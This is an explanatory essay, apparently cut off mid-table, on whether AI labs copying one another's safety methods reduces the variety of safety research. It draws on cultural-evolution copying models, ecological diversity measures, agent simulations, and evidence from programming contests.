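# Whether copying among AI labs narrows safety research

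## Copying rules, safety methods and how variety is measured

AI safety researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their makers and users want, and to keep them from causing serious harm. Much of this work happens at a handful of companies, known as labs, that build the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. Universities, non-profits and government institutes do the rest, and they all read one another's papers.

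Suppose one lab reports that a new safety method works. Its test scores go up, its product gets better, and other labs adopt the method. Because the labs have a limited number of researchers, fewer people then work on alternatives. The field loses little and saves some time if the method is as good as it looks. But if the method has a flaw that didn't show up in the test scores, every lab now has that flaw, and few researchers have recent experience with other methods.

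Two older bodies of theory help in thinking about whether copying among AI labs narrows safety research. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and habits spread through a population, have worked out what happens when people copy by different rules, and ecologists have developed ways to measure variety.

### Five kinds of safety work

Preference training adjusts a model to produce outputs that people, or AI judges following written rules, rate as better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model by linking its internal activity to concepts people can understand. Robustness work aims to keep a model's behaviour sound on inputs unlike its training data, including prompts that users write to trick it. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone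 do great damage, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Safety by design means building a system whose structure rules out certain harms, for example by giving it only narrow abilities.

A lab can do all five at once, but they draw on the same staff, computing power and attention. An evaluation alone doesn't make a model safer. A lab that adopts preference training may not have dropped anything else, so how researchers divide their effort reveals more than a list of which labs use which methods. The standard models of copying are cruder. In most of them, each team uses exactly one of two methods, and only the number of teams using each method changes.

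### Copying what pays and copying what is common

*Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) describes the biases that can steer copying. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2023) illustrates them with table tennis. An observer who tries several paddle grips and keeps the best has a direct bias. One who copies the grip of whichever player scored more points has an indirect bias. If 60% of players use a grip but 80% of newcomers adopt it, the newcomers have a frequency-dependent bias, in this case conformity.

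Payoff-biased copying, which some papers call success bias, means adopting a method because those who use it appear to get better results. It includes both the observer who tests the grips and the one who watches the score. Other labs can see a method's test scores, product gains and citations, which together make up its visible payoff. That payoff doesn't establish whether the method makes AI safe, which is much harder to observe.

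Let p be the share of teams that use a method. Alex Mesoudi's tutorial *Simulation Models of Cultural Evolution in R* (2025) derives a formula for p from individual choices. In *Model 3* of the tutorial, each team looks at one other team, picked at random. If the observer lacks the favoured method and the other team has it, the observer switches with probability s. So a share 1 − p of teams lack the method, a fraction p of those happen to look at a user, and a fraction s of those switch. The share in the next round is

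p′ = p + s·p(1 − p)

Conformist copying means adopting the most common method more often than its share of users alone would predict. It takes at least three role models to have a majority and a minority, so in *Model 5*, which follows Boyd and Richerson, each team looks at three others. If all three agree, the team does as they do. If two of the three use the method, an unbiased copier would adopt it with probability 2/3, and a conformist does so with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one uses it, the conformist's probability falls to 1/3 − D/3. At D = 1 the observer always joins the majority. Weighting every combination of role models by how often it comes up, and adding, gives

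p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is negative when the share is below one half and positive when it is above. If 40% of teams use a method and s and D are both 0.2, payoff bias raises the share to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.448. Conformity lowers it to 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.390, regardless of the method's merits. If the share had started at 60%, conformity would have raised it to about 61%.

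Unlike conformity, payoff bias therefore works well for rescuing a good method that almost nobody uses. With s = 0.1, a method that starts with 1% of teams needs about 25 rounds to reach 10%, about 22 more to reach half, and about 45 more to reach 99%. The curve is S-shaped because the speed depends on p(1 − p), so the method spreads slowly at the start, when there are few users to copy, and at the end, when few teams remain to convert.

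But the term p(1 − p) is also why the process ends in uniformity. It stays above zero as long as both methods survive, so the favoured method gains in every round. The formula does not introduce new methods, and s does not shrink as the favoured method gets crowded. Once p reaches 1, the state is stable, because a team that goes back to the old method soon meets a user of the favoured one and switches again. All of this happens whenever one method has a steady lead in visible payoff, even if it is no better at making AI safe.

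Payoff and conformity presumably both influence labs. If the two effects simply add, the method spreads only when s is greater than D(1 − 2p). With s = 0.1 and D = 0.2, more than a quarter of the teams must already use it before it can spread unaided. Below that share, conformity outweighs payoff. Hong (2022), in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, combines the two in a single decision rule and finds that a moderate level of conformity keeps out low-payoff methods while still letting high-payoff ones take over.

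Hong's model also includes a case in which payoff copying does not lead to uniformity. Before the model adds conformity, a newcomer looks at a sample of earlier adopters and, if it contains both methods, weighs each method's number of users and payoff. When the sample is large, the share of the population using the first method settles near b₁/(b₁ + b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the two methods' payoffs. A method with three times its rival's payoff is therefore used by about three-quarters of the population. The rival survives because the newcomer considers its full payoff even if only one person in the sample uses it, an advantage that rare methods do not have in *Model 3*. So the drift to uniformity depends on whether labs still notice a method with few users. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which copying the successful did make groups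 more uniform.

A lab may also copy everything a successful rival does, without working out which methods produced the success. *Model 4* in Mesoudi's tutorial covers this kind of copying. Learners choose whom to copy in proportion to that person's payoff, and the formula becomes p′ = p(1 + s)/(1 + sp), which takes the 40% in the example to 44.4% instead of 44.8%. That difference hardly matters, but the model has a more interesting result when each person has two traits, one useful and one that does nothing. If the same people tend to have both traits at the start, the useless one spreads almost as far as the useful one. Mesoudi's example is fans who copy a footballer's tattoos along with the skills. A lab that copies a successful competitor's whole training recipe could likewise pick up safety steps that contributed nothing, and to outsiders it would look as if the lab had confidence in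 those steps.

Postage stamps spread across 37 European countries along an S-shaped curve, which Mesoudi reads as national postal services copying their neighbours. But *Model 3* also cautions that people learning on their own can sometimes produce the same curve. If a safety method spreads among AI labs this way, the shape of the curve alone doesn't show whether the labs copied one another.

### Copying the people others copy

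Prestige-biased copying means adopting the methods of people whom others respect or already copy, regardless of how well those methods work. The theory comes from *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001), which argues that people defer to the skilled in order to get close enough to learn from them. Once deference is common, newcomers can copy those who receive it without judging anyone's skill.

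Copying based on reputation is most useful when success is hard to see. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) gives the example of hunting large, scattered game, where a hunter's haul may reflect luck rather than skill. Safety methods seem to be an extreme case, because their success consists largely of harm that did not happen. Reputation therefore probably counts for a lot when labs choose which methods to copy.

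It is less clear how well reputation tracks skill. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, in which a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim, the strength of his bow pull and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, researchers found no link between a man's knowledge of medicinal plants and being named by the village as important for his personal qualities. Those researchers may have confused prestige with holding office, and Jiménez and Mesoudi think the overall evidence is too weak to settle the question.

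Nakata and colleagues distinguish prestige cues that belong to a person, such as a job title or a confident manner, from cues in other people's behaviour, such as how many already copy that person. The second kind makes prestige self-reinforcing, since each new follower makes the person more attractive to the next. Egozi and Ram model this loop by treating a role model's prestige as a weighted sum of apparent success and the number of people who have already chosen that role model. When everyone weighs the two in the same way and judges success alike, the process is equivalent to drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back with another of the same colour.

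Two equally good labs start with one ball each in the urn. The first follower is equally likely to pick either lab. The second picks the same lab as the first with probability 2/3, and if so, the third also picks it with probability 3/4. Ten followers are as likely to all pick a given lab as to split five–five. If they had chosen independently, a five–five split would have been more than a hundred times as likely as all ten picking that lab.

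Egozi and Ram show that when copiers also consider how many followers a lab already has, the lab's expected number of copiers stays in line with its apparent success, but the outcome becomes more random. They compare the effect of success to natural selection and the effect of existing followers to genetic drift, the chance changes in a gene's frequency that are largest in small populations. There are only a few leading AI labs, so a method could become the standard partly because a lab with an early following happened to use it.

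### Counting approaches

To say that research has narrowed, one needs a number that falls when it does. A plain count of approaches is a poor choice, because an approach with one part-time researcher counts as much as one with a thousand. The effective number of approaches allows for this. Take each approach's share of the total effort, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the result:

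effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

An approach here is a family of safety methods based on the same idea. If 100 researchers are spread evenly over five approaches, each approach has a share of 0.2, the squared shares add up to 0.2, and the effective number of approaches (one divided by that sum) is 5. If 60 of them work on one approach and 10 on each of the others, the squares add up to 0.40 and the effective number is 2.5. If copying raises the largest group to 80 and leaves five on each of the others, the effective number drops to about 1.5, though all five approaches still have researchers. The sum of squares is the chance that two researchers picked at random (allowing the same one twice) work on the same approach.

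In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost (2006) argues for using effective numbers instead of the indices ecologists had been using. Sixteen equally common species should count as twice as diverse as eight, and the effective number does double. Shannon entropy, a popular index of how uncertain one is about which species will turn up next, rises only from 3 to 4 bits.

Effective numbers differ in how much weight they give to rare types. For the split of 60 and four tens, the plain count is 5, the version based on Shannon entropy is about 3.4, and the sum-of-squares version is 2.5. The sum-of-squares version gives the most weight to common approaches, which makes it the right one for checking whether a single approach dominates but a bad one for detecting that a tiny research line has died out.

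Measured variety also depends on where one draws the boundaries between approaches. If someone splits every approach into two equal halves and counts each half separately, the effective number doubles, even though no researcher has changed what they do. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, make the related objection that the usual measures treat any two types as having nothing in common, so six species of barnacle count as just as diverse as six very different animals. They instead give each pair of types a similarity between 0 and 1 and count similar types as partly the same. Suppose half of a field trains models on human ratings and half on ratings from AI judges. The simple formula gives 2 approaches, but with a similarity of 0.8 between them, the adjusted figure is about 1.1. Somebody has to choose the 0.8, and for safety it should reflect whether the two methods would fail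 under the same conditions.

### Between labs, within a lab, across the field

The effective number can describe one lab's work or everyone's, and one can rise while the other falls. Ecologists face the same problem when they measure the species in one wood and in a whole region, so they separate the variety within an average site, the difference between sites, and the total. For effective numbers based on Shannon entropy, Jost shows that multiplying the first two gives the third. The between-site figure ranges from 1, when all sites are identical, to the number of sites, when sites of equal size have no species in common.

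Here are three invented fields, each with four labs of equal size.

| How the labs divide their effort | Within each lab | Between labs | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab works on a different approach | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Every lab splits its effort evenly over the same four approaches | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Every lab works on the same single approach | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copying could move a field from the top row to the middle row. The labs would then look identical, but the field would still have four approaches, and each lab would use more of them than before. The bottom row is a monoculture, in which one approach has replaced the others. Evidence that labs are growing more alike is consistent with both outcomes, so it cannot by itself show that safety research has narrowed.

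Jost warns that the sum-of-squares version has no agreed way to separate variety within groups from variety between them when the groups differ in size. AI labs differ enormously in size, so the Shannon version is safer for that job. Jost also warns against measuring similarity with raw indices. In Jost's example, two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each have 50 equally common species and share none. A popular similarity measure, used with a standard index, scores their similarity at 0.99 out of 1. With effective numbers the score is 0.5, the lowest possible for two communities of equal weight.

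"The whole field" also has to include people outside the big companies. A university group may keep working on an approach that every lab has dropped, and a count of the labs' published papers would miss that group and the labs' own unpublished work.

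## Simulated researchers who copy the most successful

Researchers spend most of their time improving their methods, which the formulas for payoff-biased copying leave out. In the formulas each method has a fixed payoff, so everyone can adopt the better one without harm. In practice a method that looks mediocre now may turn out to be the best after a few years of work, and nobody will find out if everyone has dropped it. To study this, people simulate communities whose members, called agents, both copy one another and try to improve their methods.

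### Rugged landscapes

Many of these simulations use the NK model, which theoretical biologists developed to study how gene variants work together. A solution is a string of N zeros and ones, each standing for a choice between two options. For a safety method, the choices might include whether to train on human ratings and whether to filter the training data. Each choice contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the solution's payoff is the average of the N contributions.

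K is the number of other choices that each choice's contribution depends on. If K is 0, every choice has a best setting regardless of the rest, so a team can start anywhere and be sure of reaching the best solution by changing one choice at a time and keeping each change that helps. If K is above 0, changing one choice also alters the contributions of all the choices that depend on it. The computer draws a random contribution for each combination of settings of a choice and the K others it depends on, so with K = 7 each choice has 256 possible contributions.

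Suppose a solution consists of two choices, and the value of each depends on the other. Solution 00 scores 0.6, 01 scores 0.3, 10 scores 0.4 and 11 scores 0.9. A team at 00 that changes one choice at a time will reject both possible changes, because each lowers the score, and will never reach 11. If we picture the score as height, the team is on a low peak. A problem with many such peaks is called a rugged landscape.

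The team can still leave its peak by copying someone on a higher one. But if everyone copies before anyone has climbed far, they may all end up on the same low peak, with nobody higher to copy.

### Copying the best member and copying the majority

In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated 100 agents searching for good solutions, each a string of 15 binary digits (N = 15), which allows 32,768 solutions. Some landscapes had a single peak (K = 0) and others had several (K = 7). Agents started with random solutions. At each step, an agent looked at 3 or 9 of its contacts and picked either the solution with the highest payoff (the best-member rule) or the most frequent one (the conformity rule). If that solution had a higher payoff than its own, the agent switched to it. Otherwise, the agent changed one digit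 of its own solution and kept the change if it raised the payoff. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs.

On the simple landscape, every rule eventually led to the top, and the best-member rule got there fastest. On the complex one, groups that copied the best member led early on but then got stuck, because all 100 agents had gathered on one solution that no single change could improve. Conformists who looked at three contacts were slower, but they kept several solutions in use and finished well ahead. For both rules, looking at three contacts worked better in the long run than looking at nine.

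The first step helps to explain this. An agent with three randomly chosen contacts has a three-in-four chance that at least one of them is doing better, so about 75 of the 100 best-member agents copy straight away and only 25 experiment. With nine contacts, about 90 copy. Most conformists start by experimenting. A hundred random strings out of 32,768 are almost all different, so a conformist typically sees three equally common solutions, in which case its rule is to experiment. By the time a solution turns up twice in the same sample, several agents have usually reached it on their own, which means that somebody has already improved it.

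Agents who experimented but never copied did worse than the small-sample conformists, because the good solutions they found didn't spread. In a group that only copied, each agent looked at one random contact and switched to that contact's solution if the contact was doing better. This group also ended up on a single inferior peak. Its copying rule is close to the one in Mesoudi's *Model 3*.

These results don't show that labs should follow the crowd, because Barkoczi and Galesic's conformists also copied based on performance. They used popularity only to choose which solution to look at, and switched only when it scored higher than their own. Conformists who skip that comparison can swap a good method for a bad one.

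The rules also reacted in opposite ways to the shape of the network. Barkoczi and Galesic tried ten networks. In one, every agent could see every other agent, and in the other nine, each agent had 19 contacts. Those nine differed in how quickly a solution could spread. If agents know only their near neighbours, for example, a discovery needs many steps to cross the group. All nine had the same number of links, although people often describe the slow kind as sparse.

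Slow networks helped the best-member groups and hurt the conformists. Across the networks, the correlation between final payoff and diameter (the number of steps between the two agents furthest apart) was .83 under the best-member rule and −.77 under conformity. Best-member copying spreads solutions so fast that delay is useful, since it lets distant parts of the group develop different solutions before they hear about each other's. Conformists already experiment plenty and are slow to adopt a rare good solution, so they need to hear about it quickly. This would explain why slow networks did better in an earlier simulation while fast ones did better in an experiment with people.

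### Copying a better method instead of the best one

Payoff-biased copying does less damage when agents are less selective about whom they copy. *Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) compared pairs of 100-agent communities on landscapes with N = 20 and over a million solutions. Both communities in a pair started with the same solutions and the same network. In one, agents copied the best solution among their contacts, while in the other they copied a random contact who was doing better than they were. Agents copied every V rounds, where V ranged from 1 to 5, and experimented in between.

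The community that copied the most successful researchers was ahead at first and agreed on a solution sooner. The other community explored around several decent solutions before it settled on one, and its final score was higher in every combination of settings with V above 1. As Wu added links to the network, the first community's final score dropped considerably, while the other community's stayed high.

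The result was less reliable when agents copied in every round, and Wu gives an example of how it can fail. Suppose a community starts with three solutions, A, B and C, of which C is the best and A the worst. A good peak, D, lies near B, and an even better one, E, lies near C. Agents who copy the best solution all move to C and eventually find E. Agents who copy any solution better than their own split between B and C. If the group at B finds D first, the group at C may leave for D, and nobody discovers E. With longer gaps between rounds of copying, both groups have time to reach their peaks before they compare results.

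For AI labs, then, it matters how long a safety method takes to develop compared with how often labs check on one another. A lab can read a rival's paper the day it comes out, but getting a new method to work may take months or years. If labs switch whenever a rival reports something better, copying at random among the better methods would preserve less variety than it does in most of Wu's runs.

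Copying the best can also benefit an agent while making the community do worse. Wu mixed the two kinds of agent, with 40% copying anything better and the rest copying the best. This community finished above one in which everybody copied the best and below one in which nobody did. The agents who copied the best had higher payoffs early on and ended up with the same final solution as everyone else, so they benefited from the others' exploration without accepting the lower early payoffs that came with it. A lab under commercial pressure would presumably prefer to copy the best.

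### Settling too early on noisy evidence

The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a related conclusion in papers from 2007 and 2010, using a model in which agents share evidence instead of copying each other's choices. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors. An old drug works in 50% of cases and a new one in 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better, then uses Bayes' rule to revise that opinion based on their own results and those of colleagues.

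On average, the new drug succeeds in one more patient per 1,000 than the old one. Chance typically moves the number of successes in 1,000 patients by about 16 in either direction, so a few unlucky batches can convince all the doctors that the new drug is worse. They then stop using it, and since only doctors who use the drug produce evidence about it, they get no new evidence that could correct their mistake.

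Zollman compared groups in which every doctor saw all the results with rings in which each doctor saw only those of two neighbours. The rings took longer to agree but were more often right. An unlucky batch of results reached only a few doctors, so somebody elsewhere kept testing the new drug. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough for the community to test the options before settling on one. Ways to get it include restricting communication and having researchers who start with strong opinions and give them up slowly.

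Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. According to *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022), scientists in the early 20th century disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused most ulcers. In 1954 a flawed but influential study by Palmer persuaded them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the acid theory prevailed until Warren and Marshall overturned it in the 1980s. Other scholars dispute that the wide circulation of Palmer's study was what held the field back.

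Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with many more settings, at least 10,000 times each, and found that the ring's advantage holds only in a small range. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked in 51% of cases and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups, even when the drugs were nearly equally effective. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1%, the ring was right 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

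The ring helps only if there are few researchers, each round brings little data, and the options are hard to tell apart. Safety research might fit that description. A handful of labs have the most capable models, the failures people fear most are rare or have not happened yet, and two methods can score about the same on current tests. Still, Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They would rather researchers keep testing unpopular options, or require stronger evidence before declaring a winner.

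They object to isolation as a remedy but accept that communities need transient diversity, a finding that held up in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated factors that help groups solve problems, including people's reluctance to change their ways and errors in passing on messages, do so by increasing transient diversity.

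### What slow agreement costs

While a community explores, some of its members use inferior methods. In medicine, this harms patients, as Wu and O'Connor stress. They also describe models in which stubborn, poorly connected researchers learn so slowly that they might as well never agree. Outsiders can exploit a lack of consensus. Tobacco companies, for example, funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

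AI labs can avoid part of this problem. In Zollman's model, the only way to learn about a drug is to give it to patients, but a lab can study a safety method without releasing a product that depends on it. The research still takes staff time and computing power, and if a dangerous system will arrive soon, a method ready in time may be more useful than a better one that comes too late.

Wu and O'Connor would keep most effort on the leading approach and have funders pay a minority of researchers to work on others. Long grants could protect teams whose approach has gone out of fashion. Where experts disagree about what is promising, funders could use a weighted lottery to choose among proposals that pass a basic check. But the leading AI labs are businesses. Businesses fund 72% of research and development in the United States, and public funders have no say in how they spend it.

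Wu and O'Connor describe another of Wu's models, in which a small group reads everyone's results but publishes none of its own. Because the others have less evidence, they keep testing options they might otherwise have dropped. The secretive group learns from those tests and arrives at the truth more often than the rest. Unpublished safety work at companies could keep the field's research varied in the same way, though in the model only the group that withholds its results benefits.

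### When agents see only apparent success

In all these models, the payoffs agents see are unbiased. Barkoczi and Galesic's agents know exactly how good a solution is. Zollman's doctors get noisy results that are right on average, so data from enough patients would show which treatment is better. With safety methods, the visible payoff can be wrong in a way that more of the same data won't fix.

Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, built a simulation around this kind of error. Their agents are scientists studying an artificial world with three to eight variables. The variables are related in a regular way in some regions of this world and are random noise everywhere else. Each scientist runs experiments and trains a small neural network, which serves as the scientist's theory, to predict the results. Communities of 20 to 200 scientists carry out 2,500 experiments over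 300 rounds.

Every theory gets two scores. Its perceived success is how well it fits the data the scientist has collected, which are also the data used to form it. Its actual success, which the scientists never see, is how well it predicts fresh data from the part of the world that the scientist's community studies.

Those whose theories seem to be doing badly are more likely to copy. The copier picks a colleague and takes over parts of that colleague's network, with more parts changing hands if the colleague seems to be doing much better. If q measures how good a colleague's theory looks, the chance of picking that colleague is proportional to

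exp(q/T)

with an extra weight for members of the copier's own community. The number T sets the strength of success bias, or payoff-biased copying. Take two colleagues from the same community whose values of q differ by 1. At T = 10 the copier is only 1.1 times as likely to pick the better-looking one, and at T = 0.5 about seven times as likely. At T = 0.05, the lowest value in the study, the other colleague has practically no chance.

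Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings. The simulated scientists overestimated their theories even when they never copied anyone, but the gap between perceived and actual success was wider in the quarter of simulations with the strongest success bias than in the quarter with the weakest. The gap also grew as the simulated world became more complex (rank correlation .82), because actual success fell while perceived success stayed about the same.

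Strong success bias also went with much less variety in predictions. Louis and Dubova measured how far apart the predictions of scientists working on the same phenomena were. The median distance was 5.45 in the quarter with the strongest bias and 20.74 in the quarter with the weakest. The median distances between the networks' internal weights were almost the same, at 5.04 and 5.24. Counting distinct designs would therefore have missed most of the loss of variety, because theories with different weights were making much the same predictions.

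As success bias increased, the average actual success of theories hardly changed (r = −.05), but the best quarter of theories got worse (r = −.57) and the worst quarter got better (r = .36). Average perceived success went up (r = .17), so this would have looked like modest progress to the simulated researchers.

This is partly because scientists who all move to the theory that currently looks best have no other starting points from which to find a better one. Some communities with strong success bias were good at giving the most influence to the scientists whose theories were better, but their best theories still had a median error of 87.5, against 67.7 in communities without success bias. Accurate judgement mainly helped get rid of bad theories.

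The rest of the explanation is overfitting, in which a theory fits accidents of its training data and then predicts new data badly. Larger networks were more prone to overfitting, which made their theories look better than they were. Among scientists with the largest networks, influence was no longer reliably related to actual quality. These scientists still copied whatever looked successful, but their choices were no better than random.

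Louis and Dubova then used an optimisation program to search for the settings that made theories seem most successful. In all six worlds tested, it selected strong success bias and the largest networks. Compared with communities given random settings, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success. A funder or research director who judged a field by its published results could steer it in the same direction without noticing a problem.

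Of all these models, this one comes closest to the position of AI safety researchers. They can test a method on today's AI systems, but much of their concern is about more capable systems that nobody has built yet. Like the simulated scientists, they judge a method by data from the region they have explored and hope it will hold elsewhere. The simulated scientists could in principle uncover a theory's weaknesses through further experiments, because their world stays the same. Safety researchers are worse off in this respect, since they can't yet experiment on future systems.

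Louis and Dubova warn that their results may have little application to real science, where nobody knows the structure of the problem precisely. In each run, all the simulated scientists copy by the same rule. Each can hold only one theory at a time, while a large AI lab can adopt a rival's method and keep a small team on something else. The numbers for diversity and error have no counterpart in AI research, so only the direction of the effects could carry over.

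Success bias makes the best solutions worse and the worst ones better, and whether that is bad depends on the problem. Louis and Dubova distinguish strong-link problems, where progress depends on the best solutions, from weak-link problems, where avoiding failures matters more, and suggest that success bias is better suited to the latter. AI safety has both kinds. If one careless lab could cause a disaster, it helps when the weakest labs copy the stronger ones. But if much more capable systems will need a safety method that nobody has worked out yet, a field that is good at discarding bad ideas and poor at producing excellent ones is badly equipped to find it.

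### Competition for credit

Unlike the simulated researchers above, who care only about how good their solutions are, real researchers also want credit, which gives them a reason to avoid crowded approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If all the chemists use X-rays and X-rays can't reveal the structure, nobody finds it.

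Kitcher then supposes that the discoverer will win a prize and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. When n chemists use a method, let its chance of success be

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance a method would have of succeeding with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Say there are 90 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for guesswork, and k is 0.1. If all 90 use X-rays, each has about a 0.7% chance of winning. The first chemist to switch to guesswork would have a 2.9% chance, so some will switch. They stop when the chances are about even, at around 60 on X-rays and 30 on guesswork, the same two-to-one ratio as the values of p.

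The community benefits a great deal from this selfishness. With everyone on X-rays, the chance that somebody finds the structure is 60%. With the 60–30 split it is about 88%, and the best possible split, with 48 or 49 chemists on X-rays, would raise it only to 89%. (Kitcher assumes, for simplicity, that the two methods cannot both succeed.)

The mechanism can break down when a method needs a minimum number of people before it makes progress. Kitcher's second formula describes this case, with returns that start slowly, speed up and then level off. Suppose that about 23 people are enough to realise a method's full potential and that the values of p are the same as before. The only chemist to leave X-rays would now have a chance of less than 0.2%, compared with 0.7% for staying, so nobody leaves. If five leave together, each has a chance of nearly 0.8%. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director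 who can move a group at once. AI labs have managers who can do that, so this obstacle may be smaller for them than for independent academics.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens makes a related case for the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens treats the custom as a way of distributing researchers among programmes, and argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. For example, once one team has found the structure of a molecule, society gains almost nothing if another team finds it too.

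Both arguments require researchers to have some idea of each method's prospects. Shaw objects that models like Kitcher's and Strevens's assume foresight about future research that people don't have. Wu and O'Connor add that even if credit spreads researchers out, it need not do so by the right amount.

The prize has a further problem in AI safety. Kitcher's chemists can recognise a correct answer when they have one, but a method meant to control future systems may not face a decisive test for years. Until then, its inventors earn credit through visible payoff, the same signal that misled Louis and Dubova's scientists. Credit probably still pushes some researchers towards neglected approaches, particularly at universities, where publishing an idea first counts for a lot. A company has less reason to care about being first, since it can use a rival's method in its own products. A second success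 would also be worth much more in safety than in chemistry, because a method that works for different reasons might hold when the first one fails. But few people have a reason to look for that second method if the first team to succeed takes most of the credit.

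## Programming contests and experiments in which people copy the leader

Simulated researchers copy successful colleagues because a programmer gave them that rule, but real people may be too proud to copy or may want credit for something new. A series of programming contests recorded what people did when they could freely copy the leader. Several experiments have since compared groups that could copy with groups that could copy only slowly or not at all.

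### The MATLAB contests

Between 1998 and 2012 the software company MathWorks ran week-long programming contests in MATLAB, its own language. Participants could submit as many entries as they liked. MathWorks scored each entry mainly on how well it solved the problem and how fast it ran, with a smaller penalty for complicated code. It then published the score, the username and the code, so anyone could take the leading entry, change a few lines and submit the result. Prizes were things like T-shirts, and people competed mainly for reputation. No program could solve the problems perfectly in the time available, so there was always room for improvement.

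Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed 47,967 entries from 19 contests, which averaged about 120 participants each. They measured how similar two entries were in the way ecologists compare communities, with lines of code in place of species. Similarity is twice the number of lines the entries share, divided by the total number of lines in both, so two 100-line entries with 90 lines in common score 2 × 90 / 200 = 0.9. This measure detects copied text better than shared ideas, because two people who write the same algorithm with different variable names will have few identical lines.

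Participants copied heavily. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the current leader. Only 26% were that close to entries submitted after the leader, so people were copying the best code and not simply the latest. New lines made up at least half of the code in fewer than 4% of entries. In the later contests, participants could not see each other's code for the first two days, and most pairs of entries from those days had almost nothing in common.

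Miu and colleagues call an entry a tweak if it makes a small change to the leading entry, and a leap if it has little in common with the leading entry. About 6% of entries took the lead. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among those that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely to succeed as a leap. Leaps that failed also tended to fail badly. But successful leaps improved the score by about 11 times as much as successful tweaks, on average.

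Together, these figures suggest that an average leap, failures included, advanced the best score slightly more than an average tweak, though the gains varied so much in size that this is only a rough estimate. Participants might still tweak more than is good for the group, because someone who attempts a leap risks losing days of work in a one-week contest, and if the leap succeeds, everyone else can copy it within minutes.

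The code became less varied as the contests went on. Miu and colleagues split each contest's entries, in order of submission, into 100 batches and measured the distinct lines of code in each batch as a share of all the lines submitted in that contest. The share fell by about 13% with each further tenth of the entries, or by roughly three-quarters over a whole contest.

The decline was uneven, with participants converging on different solutions at different times. In a May 2007 contest based on peg solitaire, they gathered on one family of solutions, refined it, and then moved together to another, and later to a third. In November 2009 they went back to a family they had already left. Going back was easy because the old code was still online and anyone could run it. An AI lab might find it harder to return to a line of safety research it had dropped, because it would still have the papers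 but might have lost the people who knew how to do the work.

Copying also had large benefits. On average, the best entry in a contest scored 40 times better than the first. A typical entry contained lines copied directly from about three earlier ones, but because those also contained copied lines, it included lines that had first appeared in 49 different entries. Entries that took the lead combined lines from 19 people on average. Participants didn't have to study all that work, because the leading entry already contained the useful parts.

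Miu and colleagues describe the participants' behaviour as payoff-biased copying, though they note that the result looked like conformity. Once many people have copied the leader, the best code is also the most common, so an observer who sees only the shared code can't tell whether people chose it for its score or its popularity. In *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) found that prestige had a key role in how information spread in such contests, even though everyone could see exact scores. They also found that progress came mostly from people who switched between copying and innovating, rather than those who nearly always did one or the other.

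Nobody ran the same contests with the code hidden for comparison, so the data can't show how much variety would have survived without copying, or whether participants would have found better solutions. Miu and colleagues believe that the contests did not always end on the best solution, because people neglected new ideas that did not take the lead immediately.

### Open code against secret code

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran such a comparison with 733 members of TopCoder, a website for programming contests. Participants had two weeks to write a program for Harvard Medical School that would identify which gene segments made up a genetic sequence. An automatic test ran each submission on 100,000 sequences and scored it for accuracy and speed.

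Boudreau and Lakhani divided the participants at random into three groups of about 245, matched for skill. In the open group, everyone could read every submission as soon as it came in. In the secret group, participants saw everyone's scores and rankings but not their code. The mixed group worked in secret for the first week and in the open for the second. Each group had the same prize money, but in the open group half of it went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

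| | Secret | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Technical approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
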